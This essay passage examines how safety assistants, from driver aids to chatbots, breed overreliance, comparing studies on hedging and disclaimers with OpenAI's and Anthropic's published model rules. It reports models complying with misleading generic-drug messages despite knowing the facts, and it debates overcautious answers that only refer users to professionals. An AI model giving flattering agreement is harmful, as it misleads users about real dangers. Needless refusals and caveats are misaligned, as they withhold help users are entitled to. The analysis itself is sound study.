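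Some operators can continue testing during normal work. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This measures attention and also gives screeners something to find. Some evidence suggests that this kind of unpredictability helps. In the second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, automation with changing reliability caught the same share of malfunctions on average as automation with constant reliability, but people and machine together caught more when the reliability changed. When the automation shut off entirely for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than those used to changing reliability.

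A carmaker cannot test its customers by letting the car ignore a real pedestrian, so it has to use simulators and test tracks, and then study what happens on the road.

### When an assistant that breeds complacency still reduces harm

Tests of this kind will usually find some complacency, but the assistant may still be worth having. Suppose people face 1,000 dangers and, without an assistant, notice 90% of them in time. An assistant catches 95%, and people act on its warnings, but they become complacent and notice only half of the dangers it misses.

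| | No assistant | Assistant, users as careful as before | Assistant, complacent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers the assistant catches | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Dangers people catch themselves | 900 | 45 | 25 |
| Injuries | 100 | 5 | 25 |

The assistant prevents 75 injuries on balance, even though complacency causes 20 of the 25 that remain. In general, an assistant reduces injuries if

m × (1 − a) < 1 − b,

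where m is the share of dangers it misses, a is the share of those that its users catch, and b is the share of all dangers that people catch without it. Here a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, so the assistant reduces injuries as long as it misses fewer than 20% of dangers.

The calculation leaves out two effects that could reverse the result. If false alarms lead people to ignore 20% of the true warnings, and they notice none of those dangers themselves, another 190 people are injured and the assistant does more harm than good. People may also take more risks because they feel protected, and so meet more dangers, but in this example they would have to meet four times as many before the benefit disappeared.

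The benefit and the harm also fall on different people. If the assistant is no more likely to miss the dangers that people find hard to see, it saves 95 people from injury, but 20 others are hurt who would have noticed the danger on their own. The maker cannot defend its design just by pointing to the net reduction of 75 injuries, because the fair comparison is with a better design it could reasonably have built. If a clearer display helped users catch 70% of the dangers the assistant misses, instead of 50%, injuries would fall from 25 to 15.

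### Comparing injuries after release

Only data from real use can show whether these assumptions hold. The maker or a regulator has to compare injuries among similar people with and without the assistant, over the same amount of use. Counting only the accidents in which the assistant failed leaves out the injuries it prevented, and counting successful warnings includes many dangers that people would have noticed anyway.

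To detect a 20% reduction in injuries reliably, researchers need about 350 injuries in the group without the assistant. If one car in 5,000 is involved in an injury each year, they must follow almost 1.8 million cars without the assistant for a year, and about as many with it. People who choose to buy an assistant may also be more careful or drive newer cars, which would bias the comparison. A maker could avoid this bias by switching on a new feature for a random half of its customers first, provided it has no good reason to think either half will be less safe.

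Collision warning and automatic braking have done well in comparisons of this kind. Systems that steer and control the speed for long periods have not yet shown the same benefit. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined the records of Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that such systems prevented crashes. Complacency could have cancelled out a real benefit, but the result could also mean that the systems had little benefit to begin with or that drivers seldom used them.

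## How a conversational assistant should give safety advice

A smoke alarm samples the air in a kitchen, but a chatbot usually has only the user's description of the room. If the user doesn't mention a smell of gas, the chatbot can't detect it. Some chatbots can search the web or use a phone's camera, which helps, but the user still decides what to ask and where to point the camera.

The chatbot can also lose part of what the user has told it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explains that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then drops some of the history, and the user may not know which messages are gone. Someone who mentioned a heart condition at the start may wrongly assume that every later answer takes it into account.

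Unlike an alarm, which can only sound or stay silent, a chatbot produces a well-written answer whether or not it has good grounds for one. Bertina and Shakeri cite research that treats such advice as a credence good, meaning something whose quality the buyer cannot observe. Users instead judge it by its fluency and confident tone. Those signs are some guide when the advice comes from a person, since someone who talks fluently about avalanches has probably studied them, but a chatbot can be just as fluent about a slope it has no information on.

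An assistant can also give the answer a user hopes to hear. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked language models to write messages telling people to avoid a brand-name drug and take its generic equivalent, as if the two were different medicines. The GPT models complied every time, although they could match the brand names to the generic ones. They refused most of these requests once the researchers told them they could refuse and should recall the facts first. Companies have since replaced those models, but there is still a risk that an assistant will wrongly agree when a user asks, "It's safe, right?"

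### Decisions in one exchange

If any plausible reading of a message requires action within minutes, the chatbot should begin its answer with that action and ask any questions afterwards. It can often state a condition instead of asking a question, which works even if the person never replies. For example, "If this headache came on suddenly and is the worst you've had, call an ambulance now" would have helped the participant in Bean and colleagues' trial who did not know that severity mattered.

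When there is time to ask questions, an assistant should ask those whose answers would change its advice. Whether a hiker has used crampons before may determine which route to recommend, but the hiker's age probably won't. Users may give up if they are asked too many questions, so one or two are usually enough. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. In one of its examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, and the model should ask for the drug's name instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen.

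The next decision is how to state uncertainty. OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't say how much worse each one is, but that determines when to hedge. Suppose hedging a right answer costs 1, because some people then ignore it, and hedging a wrong answer saves 19, because some people then check it. Hedging is worthwhile if

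19 × (chance of being wrong) > 1 × (chance of being right),

which is true when the chance of being wrong is above 5%. For a question about film trivia, where a mistake costs little, the chatbot could tolerate much more doubt before hedging.

An assistant can be unsure of the facts and still give clear advice about what to do. Nobody can diagnose chest pain from a text message, which is a reason to get help quickly. I think OpenAI's example of a good answer about a strong smell of gas gets this wrong, given how people seem to respond to tentative wording.

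It tells the user, "you might consider leaving the area immediately", although leaving is the one step that is almost certainly right. In the next example, about a stranger lingering outside a home at night, the good answer lists steps the user "should take immediately".

The chatbot should also tell the user what it has not checked. "I haven't seen today's avalanche bulletin" is more useful than "I can make mistakes", because the user learns what to look up. If the chatbot can look up the bulletin itself, it should do so and say when the bulletin was issued.

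Some questions need a person who can examine the patient or the slope, or a source updated daily. A referral works better if it tells the user what to ask. Adam Rodman, a Harvard hospital doctor who spoke to Riddle, discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies but recommends it just before or after a medical appointment. At those times, a doctor can correct a bad answer before it does harm.

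### A mountain route, answered badly and well

Suppose Leah and her brother plan to climb the east ridge of Mount Arden, an invented peak, in October. The evening before, she messages a chatbot that cannot search the web. She says they have looked forward to the climb all year and the forecast is great, then asks, "The east ridge is safe tomorrow, right?"

A weak reply would be:

"Yes, the east ridge is a great choice for October! With a good forecast and normal fitness, you should be fine. You'll want to start early, take plenty of water and warm layers, and always check current conditions before you go."

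A better reply would be:

"I can't tell you whether the ridge will be safe tomorrow, because I haven't seen a forecast or any recent report and I don't know how experienced you are. In October the slabs below the summit often have ice on them, and a slip there could kill you. My information about the ridge is general and may be out of date, so I recommend ringing the ranger station before you leave to ask about ice on the slabs. If there is any, or nobody can tell you, I'd take the south path, which avoids them. I'd also check the forecast for the summit, not the town. If you do go up the ridge, I recommend turning round by 1.30 pm wherever you are. That assumes sunset at 6.30, four hours to get down and an hour to spare. Has either of you climbed anything like this before, and when do you plan to start?"

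In the weak reply, the assistant accepts Leah's word about the forecast and repeats it as a reason for confidence. The caution in the last sentence is too vague, because someone who has seen a sunny forecast will think she has already checked "current conditions." In the better reply, the assistant names the most important danger and tells her who would know about it and what to do if nobody knows.

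The better reply is about four times as long, and Leah may stop reading after the first sentence. She may resent the advice if she has climbed the ridge ten times. A chatbot that remembered her experience could leave out the question and most of the explanation, but it should still mention the ice, because her past climbs don't show what the slabs are like this week.

The two replies leave Leah responsible for different things. After the weak one, she is still responsible for finding out whether the ridge is safe, but she doesn't know that ice is the problem, and the chatbot has told her she should be fine. If she slips on the slabs, the advice to check conditions would be a poor excuse for the maker, because the same reply gave her a reason not to check.

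After the better reply, Leah is responsible for making the phone call, being honest about her experience and turning round in time. If she skips the call and slips on ice, it is much easier to argue that she was careless. The maker remains responsible for what the chatbot told her about the ridge. If the slabs are dry but the reply never mentioned that the ridge is notorious for falling rocks, she could have made every check and still been hurt.

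Her choice now depends on what the ranger tells her and can't be predicted from the chatbot's answer alone, so her causal responsibility, in Douer and Meyer's sense, also grows. This is fair because the reply also gave her a way to make a better choice.

### What reduces overreliance on language models

Researchers have tested several of these techniques, mostly on quiz-like questions with known answers. Expressing uncertainty can help, though the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with first-person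 doubt, participants still followed some wrong answers.

An assistant's expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear where its answers are more likely to be wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants judged the answers but did not act on them, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the changed wording would prevent.

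In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on the model more, whether it was right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Giving sources seems the more practical remedy, since makers wouldn't deliberately add contradictions. A source also lets a hiker check tomorrow's forecast.

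*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three changes to how a language model's advice is presented. The 400 participants either solved logic puzzles from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. These changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Some of the people who became more sceptical must therefore have rejected advice that would have helped them.

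An earlier paper, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested three methods: asking people to decide first, making them wait for the advice, and making them request it. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Taken together, the three methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the people most inclined to accept an answer may gain least. Deciding first is not enough on its own, because everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment did so and overreliance remained.

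None of these participants was in danger. A frightened person might read a warning more carefully or skip it to find the instructions. Asking people to commit to their own answer first would be a bad idea in an emergency because it would delay them.

### The price of warning everyone

Warnings can harm people who should have followed the advice, and this harm is easy to underestimate because most answers from a good assistant are right. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, and the assistant is right for 900 of them and wrong for 100. Without a warning, 90% of people given right advice follow it, as do 80% of those given wrong advice. A warning lowers these figures to 85% and 60%. The last row of the table shows the result if the assistant attaches the warning to only 170 answers, including 70 of the wrong ones.

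| Warning | People who follow right advice | People who follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 80 |
| On every answer | 765 | 60 |
| On the 170 most doubtful answers | 805 | 66 |

Warning everyone stops 20 people from following wrong advice but leads 45 others to ignore right advice. This is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as ignoring right advice. That is far from certain in medicine, where the right advice may be to go to hospital. The targeted warning stops 14 people from following wrong advice and leads only five others to ignore right advice. The percentages are invented, but the more accurate an assistant becomes, the more harm a universal warning does relative to the harm it prevents.

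### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the company's models to give users information on medical, legal and financial matters, but not definitive advice that is better left to a licensed professional. It adds that users "should not rely solely on the model response" on these matters. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. A good answer explains the likely cause and says which kinds of dizziness need a doctor, while a bad one states, "You have orthostatic hypotension." If Scott Winters's allegations are true, ChatGPT gave a diagnosis of dysautonomia four months before this version appeared, which was much closer to the bad answer.

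Some rules are easier to override than others. Nobody can override the instruction to try to prevent imminent physical harm. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can override the rule about professional advice. The instruction to express uncertainty is a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override. A user who demands a one-word answer about a mountain route might therefore get one without a caveat, though the model should still take extra care when the stakes are high.

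OpenAI also tries to keep its models from being too cautious. If a live video shows a user leaving a lit stove, the model should say nothing until black smoke comes from the pan. If a user asks how to handle a kitchen knife, OpenAI considers it unhelpful to recommend only professional guidance. Yet its ideal response to a first-time chainsaw user is almost the same recommendation. Chainsaws are more dangerous, which explains the difference, but the user learns nothing about kickback or protective clothing and may start cutting anyway.

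In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably rely on an AI without checking everything themselves, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. Anthropic also asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. This standard is more realistic than telling users not to rely on the answer alone, because many will. It also demands more of the maker, because users can adjust their trust only if they have some way to learn how often the chatbot is wrong.

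Both companies give considerable weight to autonomy. OpenAI wants its models to help users make decisions without making decisions for them. Anthropic wants Claude to generally favour a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person, and it treats needless caveats and refusals as drawbacks. Leah's climb only partly fits that description because her brother may be relying on her judgment.

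Anthropic requires Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. OpenAI promises users of its own products "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It encourages other companies that use its models to offer the same, but does not require it.

OpenAI has revised its text twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December update mainly concerned teenagers. The update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both August changes are directly relevant to a question like Leah's.

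### How the models behave

A company's published rules are evidence of how it wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution that these figures are not weighted by importance, so a lapse in style counts as much as dangerous advice.

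The test had 596 prompts for 225 requirements, or fewer than three each. All the prompts were short, everyday conversations, so the test could not detect a problem that develops over months, such as the one Winters alleges. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also received the highest score. Researchers had checked the grading instructions against human judgments, but a model may still favour answers that resemble its own.

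Explicit disclaimers have meanwhile almost disappeared. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. This doesn't show that the advice became more dangerous, because an answer without a disclaimer can still refer the reader to a doctor. But OpenAI's rule is that advice on medical topics should include a disclaimer or a referral, and the models were rarely following it by including a disclaimer. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting caveats can make answers sound more certain, which would work against the cut in declarative phrasing. The announcement gives no figures for either change.

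### The dispute over caution

People who want fewer warnings argue that users ignore them. Users probably do ignore a fixed label under every conversation, which gives no information about the answer above it. They are less likely to ignore a disclaimer they are seeing for the first time, since Bo and colleagues found that theirs had some effect. Their experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last, but research on false alarms suggests it would fade if the disclaimer appeared on every answer.

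Critics of warnings also say that they shift blame to the user. Leib and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since people who ignored good advice were punished more harshly. If the same holds for carelessness, a vague instruction to "check conditions" could make Leah look worse to a jury without making her any safer. A specific warning also shifts some responsibility to her, but it gives her information she can use.

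The most serious objection to caution is that it withholds help from people who have nowhere else to go. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. It is plausibly better than nothing, but many people can use a search engine or a health website, and the older chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial were no better than these at helping people choose what to do.

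Supporters of caution argue that confident answers lead people to rely on the system more than they should. The experiments on explanations and Shaw and Nave's experiments with wrong chatbot answers support this view. But participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often ignored correct suggestions, and more hedging could have led them to ignore even more.

The evidence therefore favours caution specific to each answer over constant warnings or none. It also favours firm advice when the right action is clear, even if the diagnosis is uncertain. "See a doctor" is incomplete advice for someone who cannot afford one. A better answer would name the symptoms that justify an emergency visit whatever it costs, suggest a free nurse helpline or clinic if there is one, and explain what to watch for overnight.
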